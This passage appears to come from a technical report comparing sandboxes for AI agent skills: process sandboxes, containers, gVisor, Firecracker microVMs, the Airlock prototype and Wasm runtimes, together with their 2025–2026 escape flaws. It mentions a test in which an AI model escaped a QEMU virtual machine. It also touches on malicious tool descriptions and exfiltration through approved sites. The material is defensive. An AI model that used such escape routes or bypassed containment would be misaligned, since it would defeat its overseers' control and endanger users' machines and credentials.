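Suppose a malicious update tries to open Ana's private key, `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`. The source file *sandlock_core/context.rs* on docs.rs shows that calls to open files also go to the supervisor, which substitutes its own version of a few system files. The key isn't one of them, so the supervisor lets the call continue. The kernel looks up the path, finds no Landlock rule that allows reading there and returns "permission denied". Changing the path after the supervisor has checked it wouldn't help the script, because Landlock would check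 the new path too.

The script can ignore the error and finish the summary as usual, so Ana may never learn of the attempt. Landlock can record refusals in the system's audit log, but by default it doesn't do so for a program that another program has sandboxed. The launcher has to turn this logging on if refused attempts are to be used as evidence against a skill.

The policy still lets the script write any text into Reports and send the broker any request. The script can probably also change the permission settings of Ana's key, since Landlock doesn't cover that operation and Sandlock doesn't block it by default.

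### What ten checks can establish

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks to see whether Sandlock enforces its rules:

- Four tested reading and writing, inside and outside the permitted folders.
- Two tested connections, one to a permitted host and one to another host.
- Two tested a pipeline, a chain of separately sandboxed commands in which each passes its output to the next. A command with access to a private folder could read it, and its neighbour without access could not.
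- Two tested the limits on processes and memory.

All ten gave the expected result. Python, Node and two common development tools also ran unmodified once they could access their temporary folders, so strict file rules don't have to break ordinary scripts.

These are the developers' own checks, and each makes a straightforward request and records the answer. They show that the rules take effect, but none involves an attacker looking for a way around them. The checks don't test the protection against the race or the rules for web requests, and none includes a real malicious skill.

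The limits on memory and processes are also weaker than a passing test result suggests. The supervisor adds up the memory a program requests through certain system calls, so it misses any growth that happens by other means. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for buggy code, but recommend the kernel's own resource controls against a program that is trying to exhaust the machine's resources.

### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

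A default-deny policy lists what a skill may do and blocks everything else, while a denylist blocks only what it lists. Sandlock uses both. Its file rules deny every path that the user hasn't granted, while its seccomp filter mainly blocks system calls that Sandlock's developers consider dangerous. The filter's default denylist has 35 entries, including the debugging calls that read another process's memory (*sandlock_core/sys/structs.rs*, on docs.rs).

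A denylist can only cover the system calls its writer knows about, and Linux keeps adding new ones. In 2019 it gained io_uring, which lets a program queue file and network operations for the kernel to carry out without a separate system call for each. A filter that checks connection calls doesn't catch a connection made through the queue. Sandlock blocks io_uring, but a denylist written in 2018 could not have included it. Linux also adds variants of older calls. It now has three calls for opening a file by path, and according to a comment in Sandlock's code, if the supervisor's list omitted one, a program could use it to bypass the substituted system files.

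Landlock itself shows how hard this problem is to avoid. It denies by default only the kinds of action that a sandbox's developer has told it to control, so that a kernel update doesn't break existing programs. As a result, old sandboxes don't benefit from new restrictions. Landlock has been able to restrict TCP connections since version 4 of its interface, but UDP, another common network protocol, only since version 10. A sandbox written for a version in between leaves UDP open, even on a new kernel, unless it blocks UDP by other means, as Sandlock does with seccomp. Version 12 adds stricter rules for administrative privileges. Once a sandbox controls that category, Landlock also denies any privilege that Linux introduces later, unless a rule allows it.

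Lists of forbidden files and destinations go out of date even faster. Anthropic warns that read access to a project folder can expose credentials, and it lists ten kinds of file to remove first, from cloud keys to package registry tokens. Every new developer tool can add another kind. Sandlock also offers a network denylist, which can protect an internal network but leaves the rest of the internet open, including any server an attacker has just set up. Blocking commands by name is weaker still. The README has an example that blocks the download tool curl, but Wang and Zheng acknowledge that hostile code can rename such a tool or write its own.

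An exception inside a permitted folder is also a small denylist. Landlock rules only add rights within a policy, so one policy can't grant Ana's home folder and then withhold `.ssh`. Sandlock accepts such exceptions, but its code relies on the supervisor to enforce them, although the README lists them among the kernel-enforced rules. Granting only the folders a skill needs avoids the need for exceptions.

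Default-deny is harder to apply to system calls. An ordinary Python script makes dozens of different ones, and a library update may introduce another, causing the skill to fail with an error that few users could interpret. Sandlock uses default-deny for files and hosts, where the allowlists are short, and a denylist for system calls. This compromise seems reasonable for desktop use.

The compromise still lets the skill use a large part of the kernel, which also runs the rest of the machine and enforces the sandbox's rules. A flaw in the code behind any permitted call could therefore let a script escape. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws. For hostile code on a machine that several customers share, they recommend a microVM, a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel.

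## Containers and virtual machines: how much is shared with the host

Bubblewrap uses namespaces to hide files from a script. Namespaces are a Linux kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine normally shares. The group can have its own file tree (a mount namespace), list of running programs (a process namespace), or network addresses and connections (a network namespace). In a user namespace, a process can run as root, the administrator account, while having only an ordinary user's privileges on the rest of the machine. A container combines several namespaces with control groups, which limit a group's memory, processor time and number of processes.

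Users usually start containers through a daemon, a background service such as Docker's. The daemon unpacks an image, which is a stack of read-only layers with the files the program needs, and puts a writable layer on top. It then calls a container runtime, which creates the namespaces, mounts the folders, applies the limits and the seccomp filter, and starts the program. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, the default runtime under Docker, Podman and Kubernetes is runc.

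A container image has no kernel of its own, so ten skills in ten containers all make their system calls to the same kernel, which also runs the user's desktop. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared the default settings of five sandbox products on one Linux server. In Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, 28 checks revealed ten identifying details of the host, including its exact kernel version and the serial numbers of its disks. In E2B, which uses virtual machines, the same checks revealed none. Such details do little damage alone, but an attacker can use the kernel version to work out which known flaws to try. Docker's default filter allows 361 system calls, and a flaw in the kernel code that handles any one of them could affect every container on the machine.

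### Settings that undo the isolation

Unless a container has a user namespace, the host's kernel treats its root account as root, so a program that escapes as root controls the whole machine. Docker's privileged mode also switches off most of the remaining restrictions. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona started every container in this mode. This disabled Docker's seccomp filter, which operators could not restore without changing Daytona's source code.

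Mounted folders can also undo a container's isolation. If the harness mounts Ana's home folder, the calendar script can read her SSH keys again, even if the namespaces work correctly. If the mount is writable and includes her startup files, the script can plant commands that run outside the container the next time she logs in.

Giving a container access to the container daemon is the most dangerous of these choices. Docker's daemon normally runs as root and accepts commands through a socket file. Some tools mount that file inside a container so that the program there can start other containers. But the program can choose any settings for those containers, including access to the host's entire disk, which effectively gives it root access to the host.

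A Docker command for the calendar skill that avoids all of these could look like this:

```
docker run --rm --user 1000:1000 \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --network none \
  --memory 256m --pids-limit 10 \
  -v /home/ana/skills/calendar:/skill:ro \
  -v /home/ana/Reports:/reports \
  -v /run/broker/calendar.sock:/broker.sock \
  python:3.13-slim python3 /skill/week.py 2026-12-07
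```

The script runs as an ordinary user with none of root's privileges and can't regain them. It has no network access, so the broker must offer a socket file instead of the port used in the Sandlock example. The only host folder it can write to is Reports. The harness selects a standard image instead of using one supplied with the skill.

### The runc flaws: a fault in the runtime

The origin of the image matters because the runtime must handle the image's files while it still has high privileges. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) described three flaws that let a malicious container take over the host. While building a container, runc relied on certain files inside it being what their names suggested. If an attacker substituted other files during the setup, runc would give the container write access to special files that control the kernel for the whole machine,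 or write to them itself. This made runc a confused deputy, since the container had no right to change those files.

Two of the flaws affected every known version of runc, and the third affected every version since a test release of 1.0. An attack required a container with custom mount settings, which can also be set in a Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image. People who ran only images they trusted were not exposed, but a harness that built whatever Dockerfile came with a skill was, even if it never gave the finished container a network connection or a secret. CNCF warns that in a Kubernetes cluster, an attacker who escaped could control the other containers on that machine and perhaps the cluster.

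The fix took more than 20 patches, released on 5 November 2025 in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and a test version of 1.4.0. A user namespace that excludes the host's root account also protects against two of the flaws, because the kernel then blocks the container's writes. The third flaw used runc's own privileges, so running runc without root (called rootless containers) blocks most of the harmful writes.

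AppArmor and SELinux, which let administrators add kernel-enforced rules beyond ordinary file permissions, helped less. The third flaw could stop runc from applying those rules to the container. It was a variant of a flaw from 2019, and Sarai acknowledges that the earlier fix was limited. The developers knew this kind of attack was possible and were working on a broader defence when others reported it.

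Two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws. LXC's developers don't treat such bugs in their older container system as security issues because they consider any container without a user namespace insecure. Another runc flaw followed in 2026. According to GitLab's advisory database, malicious images could exploit it under Podman and containerd, and it affects runc versions before 1.3.6 and early releases in the 1.4 and 1.5 series.

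### Copy Fail: a fault in the shared kernel

A correct runtime and a trusted image would not have been enough to protect against Copy Fail, a Linux kernel vulnerability that the security company Theori disclosed on 29 April 2026. The kernel keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, to avoid slow disk reads. CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) explains that a mistake in the kernel's cryptography interface let any program alter the cached copy of any file it could read, even without permission to change the file. The copy on disk stayed the same, so tools that check files there found nothing wrong.

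Namespaces did not help, because they separate file names but not cached file contents. In *Copy Fail*, Im (2026) points out that containers often share image layers to save space. If two containers use the same Python layer, they read the same cached copy of its files, so a compromised container could change code that the other was about to run. Im also demonstrated a takeover of the host from an unprivileged container.

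Mounted host folders brought more of the host's files within reach. Since the flaw required only read access, a read-only mount gave no protection.

Linux kernels released since 2017 had the flaw, and working attack code was public before many distributions had a fix. When Docker (2026) described its response on 27 May, Debian had a patched kernel but Ubuntu did not. Docker couldn't repair the kernel, but it could stop containers from opening the type of socket the attack needed, which they had been able to do under its default settings.

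Docker's first attempt, in version 29.4.2, used seccomp. The filter could check the socket type in the modern system call, which passes it as a direct argument. An older call, socketcall, passes the type through a pointer, which the filter can't follow. Docker therefore blocked the older call completely, which cut off the network for many 32-bit programs, including games and some older business software. Exempting containers running those programs would have reopened the hole, since a 64-bit program can make the older call too.

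Version 29.4.3 restored the call and moved the block to AppArmor and SELinux, which check the socket's type when the kernel creates it, whichever call the program used. On machines with neither system active, the older route stays open until the owner updates the kernel. On SELinux machines, the block also requires the daemon to run with SELinux support enabled. Relying on a seccomp denylist is awkward because Docker had to choose between an incomplete block and broken programs.

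A virtual machine's own kernel could have the same flaw, but CERT notes that an attacker could not use it to get from the virtual machine to the host. Im adds that gVisor also contained the attack.

### gVisor: a second kernel written as a program

gVisor, developed by Google, puts an additional kernel between the skill and the host. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the aim is to protect against untrusted programs that exploit kernel bugs. An ordinary container leaves that job to the same kernel the program is attacking.

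When the calendar script makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and passes it to the Sentry, a program that implements much of Linux's behaviour in its own code. The Sentry manages the script's memory and processes and handles the call itself. It never forwards the call to the host's kernel, although it needs to make some calls of its own to that kernel. To write the summary into Reports, which lies outside the sandbox, the Sentry uses a separate process called the Gofer to handle the file.

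Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that a seccomp filter limits the Sentry to 84 of the host's system calls. Docker allows 361, and the difference in exposure is greater than a comparison of the counts would indicate, because a script in a container can make those calls directly. In gVisor, an attacker must first take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that one of the 84 calls can reach. The Sentry also doesn't offer io_uring, which queues operations that a filter on individual calls can miss. The Gofer is another target, because it works with files on the host.

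gVisor's drawback is compatibility, since a reimplementation of Linux may lack some of its features (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *ParaCell*). gVisor can use the processor's virtualization support where the machine offers it and otherwise intercepts calls in software, so it also runs inside rented virtual machines that lack it.

gVisor's launcher has been a weak point. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-2713* describes a flaw in which the launcher, runsc, started with permissions close to root's and kept them for too long, which gave ordinary users access to restricted files. Abdollahi and colleagues also cite research that found vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code. Because the Sentry handles network traffic itself, it takes on code that the host's kernel would otherwise provide, along with the risk of new bugs there.

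### MicroVMs: a real kernel for each workload

A microVM runs a complete Linux kernel for each workload, and the processor keeps that kernel's memory apart from the host's. On Linux, this relies on KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, provides the simulated disk and network card. A flaw in KVM or the monitor can let an attacker escape the microVM.

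Amazon Web Services uses a monitor called Firecracker. *Firecracker* (2020), the paper that introduced it, explains that the developers kept KVM but replaced QEMU, a general-purpose monitor with more than 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines at the time and was written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It offers few devices, and none for USB, video or sound, so a malicious program has less code to attack.

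Suppose an update to the calendar skill contains an attack on Firecracker. The script normally has to become root inside its own virtual machine first, because only the guest kernel accesses the simulated devices. If it then exploits a bug in Firecracker, it controls an ordinary process on the host. Firecracker's companion program, the jailer, has confined that process with namespaces, control groups and a seccomp filter that allows 55 system calls, so the attacker needs another flaw to go further. A bug in KVM can be more serious, because KVM is part of the host's kernel and the jailer's restrictions don't apply to it.

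Developers found flaws in all three parts during 2026:

| Part | Flaw | Who was exposed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailer, January | It could overwrite files on the host by following a misleading link | Hosts using an affected jailer | Update Firecracker, which includes the jailer |
| Firecracker, April | A guest's root user could crash the monitor and possibly run code on the host | Versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0, only with the optional PCI devices on | 1.14.4 and 1.15.1, or PCI devices off |
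| KVM, July | A guest could crash the host | Intel and AMD machines with nested virtualization, which runs one virtual machine inside another | Update the host's kernel |

AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) covers the jailer flaw, and AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) covers the Firecracker flaw. Running code on the host through the Firecracker flaw also required unusual conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) reports that the KVM flaw affected every Ubuntu release.

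A product described as a "microVM" may not have these layers. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison, Microsandbox used a different monitor and applied no seccomp filter to it. Arrakis left nested virtualization, the feature that had the July flaw, on by default, although a skill runner rarely needs it. A fix in the monitor also protects users only once the product that includes it updates, and Arrakis still used a monitor version it had adopted in February 2025.

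Sharing folders with a virtual machine adds another program that must be trusted. Kata Containers, which runs each container or group of containers in a virtual machine, can use a service on the host to pass files in and out. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers package* lists a 2026 flaw in a configuration where this service ran as root with its own sandbox turned off. An attacker with root inside the virtual machine could use the flaw to become root on the host. For the calendar skill, a safer arrangement is to give the virtual machine its own small disk and let the supervisor copy the finished summary into Reports.

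Capable AI agents make such flaws easier to find. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped an ordinary QEMU virtual machine three times but only froze the host when run against Firecracker. An agent loop might search for new flaws while it runs, which a fixed script can't do. This is another reason to keep secrets out of the agent's virtual machine and discard the machine after each job.

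### Airlock: a supervisor that does not trust the host

Even with a microVM, the supervisor and the credential broker usually run on the host, so an escape endangers both. Airlock, the November 2026 prototype by Abdollahi and colleagues, avoids this by moving the supervisor and the credentials into a separate virtual machine from the agent's. Both virtual machines are confidential, meaning that the processor protects their memory even from the host's kernel. The design uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, in which a small layer of trusted firmware controls access to each machine's memory.

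The threat model is unusually severe because the attacker controls the agent's virtual machine and may also have the help of the host's operating system. The agent's machine has no disk or network card, so it must send file and network requests to the supervisor's machine through memory that the host can't read.

If the calendar skill ran in Airlock, its request would carry a fake token. The supervisor would check the address and method against the user's policy, replace the fake token with the real one and open the connection itself. It would also check every file operation, so a script that had taken over its kernel still couldn't read a forbidden file. The supervisor would record each new encrypted web connection in an append-only log outside the device before letting it proceed.

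These protections hold as long as the supervisor's machine, the processor and the firmware work correctly. Under the same condition, Airlock also guarantees that the host can't read or alter messages between the two machines, and that the agent can't change or suppress the log.

An attacker who later compromises the supervisor's machine can misuse the credentials and write false log entries, but can't change entries already in the external log. The last few seconds of file activity may be missing.

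Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, faults in the processor or firmware, and attacks that only stop the system from working. Some hidden channels remain, such as the timing of operations. A carelessly built website could also repeat the real token in its reply. Like OpenShell, Airlock runs an agent's skills together, so by default it doesn't protect them from one another.

No commercial processor had the required Arm features when the researchers built Airlock. They used an emulator to check that it worked, and measured its speed on a development board that imitated the missing protection in software. The case for its security therefore depends on the design and on Arm's specification, and nobody has yet tried to break it on real hardware. Versions for Intel and AMD processors remain future work.

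### What each option has to trust

The trusted computing base looks different when it is defined by which failures would let a skill escape. Isolation in every row below also depends on the processor working correctly.

| Option | Kernel that answers the skill | Software that must work correctly | What an attacker must defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's | Host kernel, launcher, any supervisor of system calls | One flaw in the host kernel or the launcher |
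| Container | The host's | Host kernel, runtime, daemon | One flaw in the host kernel or the runtime |
| gVisor | The Sentry | Host kernel, Sentry, Gofer, launcher | The Sentry and then the host kernel, or the Gofer or launcher |
| Firecracker | The guest's own | Host kernel with KVM, Firecracker, jailer | KVM, or Firecracker and then the jailer's restrictions |
| Airlock | The guest's own | Firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine | The firmware or the supervisor's virtual machine |

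The host's kernel is in the trusted computing base of every option except Airlock. gVisor and Firecracker make the kernel safer to rely on by limiting how much of it the skill can reach, though they add code of their own. Airlock needs a second complete Linux kernel for the supervisor, so its trusted computing base is not small either. Airlock's advantage is that the agent can reach that second kernel only through two narrow channels.

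The third column should also include any proxy or broker that a harness adds. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors in its products have been dependable, but that the network proxy it wrote itself failed.

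## WebAssembly sandboxes: a private memory and a short list of permitted functions

WebAssembly (Wasm) is a portable instruction format whose programs can access only their own memory and use only the functions that the surrounding program, called the host, supplies. Wasm programs can't make system calls, whereas a skill's script in a container or virtual machine runs unmodified and still makes system calls to a kernel. Browsers have run Wasm code from untrusted websites for nearly a decade. Outside the browser, a program called a runtime runs the code. IronClaw and Wassette, which both run tools for AI agents, use the Wasmtime runtime from the Bytecode Alliance, a group of companies and universities that develops Wasm software.

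### From source code to machine code

Suppose the author of the calendar skill rewrites it in Rust, a language that compiles easily to Wasm. The code then goes through five steps:

1. The author's compiler turns the source code into a module, a file of Wasm instructions that can run on any type of processor. The module lists its imports, which are the functions it needs from the host, and its exports, which are the functions the host may call.
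2. On the user's machine, the runtime validates the module. It checks that every instruction receives values of the right type and that every call and jump has a legal destination.
3. The runtime compiles the module to machine code for the user's processor. Wasmtime has two compilers for this. Cranelift, the default, optimises the code, while Winch is simpler and newer.
4. The runtime creates an instance, a copy of the module with its own memory, and connects each import to a host function. If the host doesn't supply one of the imports, this step fails.
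5. The host calls an export, such as a function that summarises the week.

A hostile author can use any compiler or write the Wasm instructions by hand, so the user's protection comes entirely from the runtime.

IronClaw, an open-source personal agent, validates and compiles a tool once, when the user registers it. It then creates a fresh instance for every run, so the tool can't carry data in its memory from one run to the next. IronClaw also discards any instance that fails, according to its *WASM sandbox for untrusted tool execution*.

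### The memory rule

A module keeps its data in linear memory, a single block of bytes numbered from zero. An instruction that reads or writes *n* bytes specifies the position as an index *i*, which the program calculates, plus a fixed offset *o*. If the memory is *L* bytes long, the runtime allows the access only if

*i* + *o* + *n* ≤ *L*

Memory usually comes in pages of 65,536 bytes, so the bytes in a one-page memory are numbered from 0 to 65,535. If a module tries to read four bytes at index 65,534 with an offset of 0, the index, offset and length add up to 65,538. This exceeds 65,536, so the runtime refuses the read, even though the first two bytes are inside the memory. Reading two bytes at the same index would be fine, because the sum is exactly 65,536. A refused access causes a trap, which stops the module immediately.

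The runtime has to add the index and offset without wrapping around. In 32-bit arithmetic, 4,294,967,295 plus 1 gives 0, so a faulty check could treat an address far outside the memory as its first byte. ClojureWasm, a small runtime, avoids this by adding the two as 33-bit numbers. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* describes a related flaw from 2023, in which Cranelift calculated 35-bit addresses on x86-64, the processor type in most PCs. This let a module read or write up to 32 gigabytes away from the start of its memory.

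Checking every access in software takes time, so runtimes often let the processor do it. The runtime reserves a large range of addresses after the linear memory and marks it as inaccessible. If a module touches this guard region, the processor reports a fault, which the runtime turns into a trap. In the example, the third byte falls in the guard region, so the whole read fails. By default, Wasmtime protects ordinary 32-bit memories this way and adds no explicit checks. According to Wasmtime's *Security*, the runtime also places a 2-gigabyte guard region before the memory, in case a compiler bug turns a large offset into a negative one. The 2023 flaw was serious because it could produce addresses beyond the guard region.

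Some newer modules use 64-bit indexes. Their range is too large to reserve, so the compiler must insert an explicit check before each access.

### Control flow and resource limits

In an ordinary program, the addresses that functions return to are in the same memory as other data. An attacker who can overwrite one can redirect the program. Wasmtime keeps these addresses outside linear memory, where the module can't reach them. When a module calls a function through a table, the runtime checks that the function has the expected type. Every call must enter a function at its start.

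These rules protect the host but don't prevent bugs in the module. If the calendar tool has a bug that lets a long event title overwrite a neighbouring variable, an attacker could still send an invitation that changes the tool's requests to the host.

A valid module can also loop forever, so the host needs to limit how much work the module does. Wasmtime can give a module a budget of instructions, called fuel, and stop it when the budget runs out. Monperrus's coding agent runs only Wasm and allows each program 20 billion instructions. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Willison (2026) chose 20 million units of fuel but was not confident in the number. The projects run different kinds of code, but the thousandfold difference suggests that choosing a budget is mostly guesswork.

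Monperrus prefers fuel to a time limit because the computer's workload doesn't affect where the module stops. Monperrus also argues that stopping between two instructions leaves nothing half done. That is true of a single instruction, but a program that updates two files can still run out of fuel after updating the first.

Fuel doesn't run down while a module waits for a host function, for example during a slow web request. IronClaw therefore combines fuel with a time limit. It also caps memory at 10 megabytes by default.

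### Imports, WASI and components

A module without imports can only compute. The host can pass it data and read its answer, but Wasm has no instructions for opening a file, connecting to a server, starting a program or reading the clock. The answer may still be dangerous, because text for a language model can contain a prompt injection and text for a terminal can contain control sequences that trigger commands. Wasmtime makes such sequences harmless before sending output to a terminal.

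A module needs host functions to do anything else. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of them, covering files, clocks and network connections. Its file functions use capabilities, which are specific permissions given explicitly to the module rather than inherited from the user. The host opens a folder and passes it to the module, which can open only files inside that folder. In Monperrus's agent, each recorded tool call includes the list of folders, so a supervisor can refuse a folder outside the project and an auditor can later see which files a program could have changed.

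Basic Wasm functions exchange only numbers. To pass a string, a module gives the position and length of the text in its memory, and the host has to read it from there. The component model, a newer standard, adds types such as strings and lists, along with a language for describing interfaces. A component is a module packaged with such a description. The calendar skill's could look like this:

```
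world calendar-summary {
  import get-events: func(first-day: string, last-day: string)
    -> result<string, string>;
  export summarise: func(first-day: string) -> string;
}
```

The component can request events and return a summary. It can't create an event or contact another website, because it has no function for either. The host must still check that the dates in each `get-events` call cover only the week the job needs.

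Wassette uses these descriptions to offer components to agents as tools. Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) demonstrates it with a component that downloads web pages. The component starts without network access, and the user has to approve each domain. Microsoft argues that it would be difficult for a malicious tool to send out any sensitive data it obtained. This is convincing if the data would go to a server that only the attacker uses, but less so if the attacker has an account on an approved site, which is how files left Cowork. According to a June 2026 copy of Wassette's README, Microsoft did not yet consider the software ready for production.

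### IronClaw's tool interface, function by function

A general-purpose agent needs broader functions than `get-events`. IronClaw's *WASM Tool Sandbox Interface*, from version 0.4.0, gives a tool six host functions. Every tool can use the first two in the table, and the other four need a permission.

| Host function | What a tool can do | Built-in limits | How a malicious tool could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
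| `log` | Record a message | 1,000 messages per run, 4 KB each | Write misleading entries |
| `now-millis` | Read the time | Precise only to a millisecond | Time its own operations |
| `workspace-read` | Read a file in the agent's workspace | Relative paths only, without ".." | Collect private text |
| `http-request` | Send a web request | Approved hosts and paths, limits on size and rate | Send data to an approved address |
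| `tool-invoke` | Run another tool | Only tools that the host has given an alias | Borrow the other tool's authority |
| `secret-exists` | Check whether a named secret exists | Approved names only, never the value | Learn which services the user has set up |

None of the permitted functions writes a file, lists a folder or starts a program. The calendar tool would therefore have to return its summary as text, and the harness would save it in Reports. `workspace-read` returns the same empty result whether a file is missing or forbidden, so a tool can't use it to find out which private files exist.

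`http-request` needs the most careful policy. IronClaw attaches credentials outside the tool, so a request can use the user's account even though the tool never receives the token. Many services use the same address for reading and creating events and distinguish the two by the request's method, so a rule that covers only the host and path would allow both.

`tool-invoke` can make another tool a confused deputy. For example, a calendar tool that is not allowed to contact other websites but is allowed to run an email tool can send the week's appointments to a stranger, unless the email tool or the supervisor checks who the email tool is acting for.

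The tool in turn exports three functions. `execute` performs the task, `schema` returns the input format, and `description` returns the text the model uses to decide whether to call the tool. The tool's author writes this text, and it goes straight into the model's context, so a Wasm sandbox would not have stopped the misleading app description in the *ACE* study.

This interface may not match the current product. The documentation for version 0.22.0 still listed the same six kinds of function, but NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.0.0* (2026) announced in July that the agent had been rebuilt from scratch, including the part that runs extensions. On 6 August, NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.1.0* (2026) introduced an optional sandbox but acknowledged that the sandbox's egress allowlist, the list of network destinations that sandboxed code may reach, was not yet connected. Three weeks later, NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.4.0*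 (2026) added a persistent container for each user and a proxy that keeps secrets away from sandboxed code. Programs installed in that container remain between commands, which is convenient but gives up the clean start of a fresh Wasm instance.

### The Wasmtime flaws of 2026

A short list of host functions protects the user only if the runtime works correctly. On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's developers published 12 security advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that they found 11 of the flaws with language models. A user found the other in ordinary use.

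The developers built a system of several agents that searched the code and tried to confirm each suspected flaw with a working exploit. They focused on the two compilers and on runtime code that bypasses some of Rust's memory protections. Of the 11 flaws, four were in Winch, two were in Cranelift, and three were in the code that passes strings between components. One Winch flaw and one Cranelift flaw were critical because a module could use either to escape the sandbox. Two more critical flaws followed in October, according to the vulnerability tracker vuln.today.

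| Disclosed | Critical flaw | Who was exposed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Cranelift could check one address and use another | 64-bit Arm machines, only with 64-bit memories on and Spectre protections off | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
| 9 April | Winch could let a module access the host's memory | Hosts that had chosen Winch over the default compiler | Releases of 9 April |
| 23 October | A Cranelift flaw dating from 2020 | 64-bit Arm machines | 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4 |
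| 23 October | Cranelift could mix up values in a specially written or very large function | Versions before 36.0.19, and 37.0.0 to 42.x | 36.0.19 |

In the April Cranelift flaw, the machine code calculated an address twice, once for the bounds check and once for the access. A faulty translation rule could make the two results differ, so a module could pass the check and then read or write anywhere in the host's memory. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* details the conditions. Wasmtime enables support for 64-bit memories by default, but it also enables protections against Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit a processor's speculative execution. With those protections on, the compiler never produces the faulty code, so the default settings were safe.

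The Winch flaw had a working demonstration on Arm, and the same mistaken assumption was present in theory on x86-64. Neither April flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, historically the most common choice in production. October's second flaw probably did, because the fault was in how Cranelift numbers values before it produces code for a particular processor.

Researchers had formally verified Cranelift's translation rules, proving mathematically that each rule preserves the meaning of the code. The proof did not reveal the April flaw because it covered an older set of rules. Wasmtime 32.0.0 had introduced the faulty rule, and nobody had updated the mathematical model to match. Once the developers updated the model, verification revealed the flaw. They now plan to run the verification on every change to the rules.

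Fuzzing, or testing a program with many generated inputs, had gaps too. The service Wasmtime relies on for continuous fuzzing has no Arm machines. The string tests checked that valid strings arrived correctly, but didn't fuzz the code with invalid ones. The developers think fuzzing with invalid strings could have found all three string flaws.

The April search turned up nothing new after its second week, but this does not show that few serious flaws remained. The Arm flaw disclosed in October had already been in Cranelift for almost six years. Less severe flaws also kept appearing. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (Crichton, 2026) announced fixes for flaws of up to moderate severity, and *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) announced a fix for at least one flaw of high severity.

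IronClaw, which embeds Wasmtime, received an update on 26 May, when NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v0.29.0* (2026) listed a newer Wasmtime that resolved a security advisory.

### When a host function is at fault

A host function can break the isolation even if the compiler is correct. When one component passes a string to another, the host gets an address from the receiving component for where in its memory to write the text. In one of the April flaws, the host didn't check this address, so a malicious component could make the host write up to 4 gigabytes away from the start of the component's memory.

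GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime-Wasi package* describes another flaw, not involving a memory error, that let a module overwrite a file the host had shared as read-only. WASI let the module create a hard link, a second name for the same file, in a folder where it was allowed to write. Wasmtime then applied that folder's permissions to the file. If a harness had shared the calendar skill's settings as read-only and Reports as writable, the skill could have changed its own settings.

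Limits on linear memory also don't cover memory that the host uses on the module's behalf. A module could use Wasmtime's WASI functions to make the host allocate enough memory to crash. Settings to prevent this already existed, but NixOS notes that they became safe by default only in Wasmtime 42.0.0. Alpine Linux's *CVE-2026-54786* covers a similar flaw that let a module exhaust the host's limit on open files. Hosts that gave modules no file access were not affected.

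IronClaw 0.22.0 avoided the file flaws because it offered no WASI file functions, only its own `workspace-read`. A smaller interface leaves less room for mistakes, but IronClaw's developers still have to get their own path checks right. Wasmtime's denylist of special Windows device names, such as COM1, missed the same names written with superscript digits until 2024.

### Secrets in the same process

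Unlike separate processes, two Wasm instances in one process share an address space with each other and the host. The runtime isolates them through the machine code it generates and the guard regions it sets up. If that code calculates a wrong address, the processor treats the access as an ordinary read, because the program has permission to read all of the process's memory.

The damage then depends on what else the process holds. IronClaw 0.22.0 kept its Wasm runtime and the code that attaches credentials in the same module. NEAR AI's *IronClaw* shows agent workers running inside the main process as well as in Docker containers. With this design, a tool that escaped the sandbox through a critical Cranelift flaw could probably read a token while the agent was adding it to a request. If the tool could also write to memory, it might change the list of approved addresses.

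Smaller leaks can expose secrets too. One low-severity Winch flaw could reveal data from the host's stack, where a program keeps the values it is using. Another April flaw could, in certain configurations, expose data left in one instance's memory to the next instance, so one skill could see data that another had processed. Wasmtime had fixed a similar leak in 2022.

Speculative execution adds a risk that doesn't depend on a bug in the runtime. A processor often predicts the result of a check and continues before the result is ready. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the work, but traces remain in the cache, its small store of recently used data. A Spectre attack makes the processor read a forbidden value before the check finishes, then infers the value by timing later memory accesses.

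Wasmtime has some protections against this. When a module looks up a function in a table, the compiled code keeps a wrong guess from leading to an address outside the table, and it protects branches with many possible destinations in a similar way. Cranelift also protects the explicit bounds checks on memory. Wasmtime's documentation calls these measures basic and says research is still under way.

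Such an attack is hard in practice. In Bytecode Alliance's *Stream*, a discussion among Wasmtime developers, one participant points out that an attacker has to repeat the leak many times. The next instance may also run in a different part of memory or in a different process. A tool that runs all day gives an attacker many more chances than a calendar tool that runs for a second each morning. Withholding the clock makes timing harder, although a tool can sometimes measure time indirectly, for example from a server's replies.

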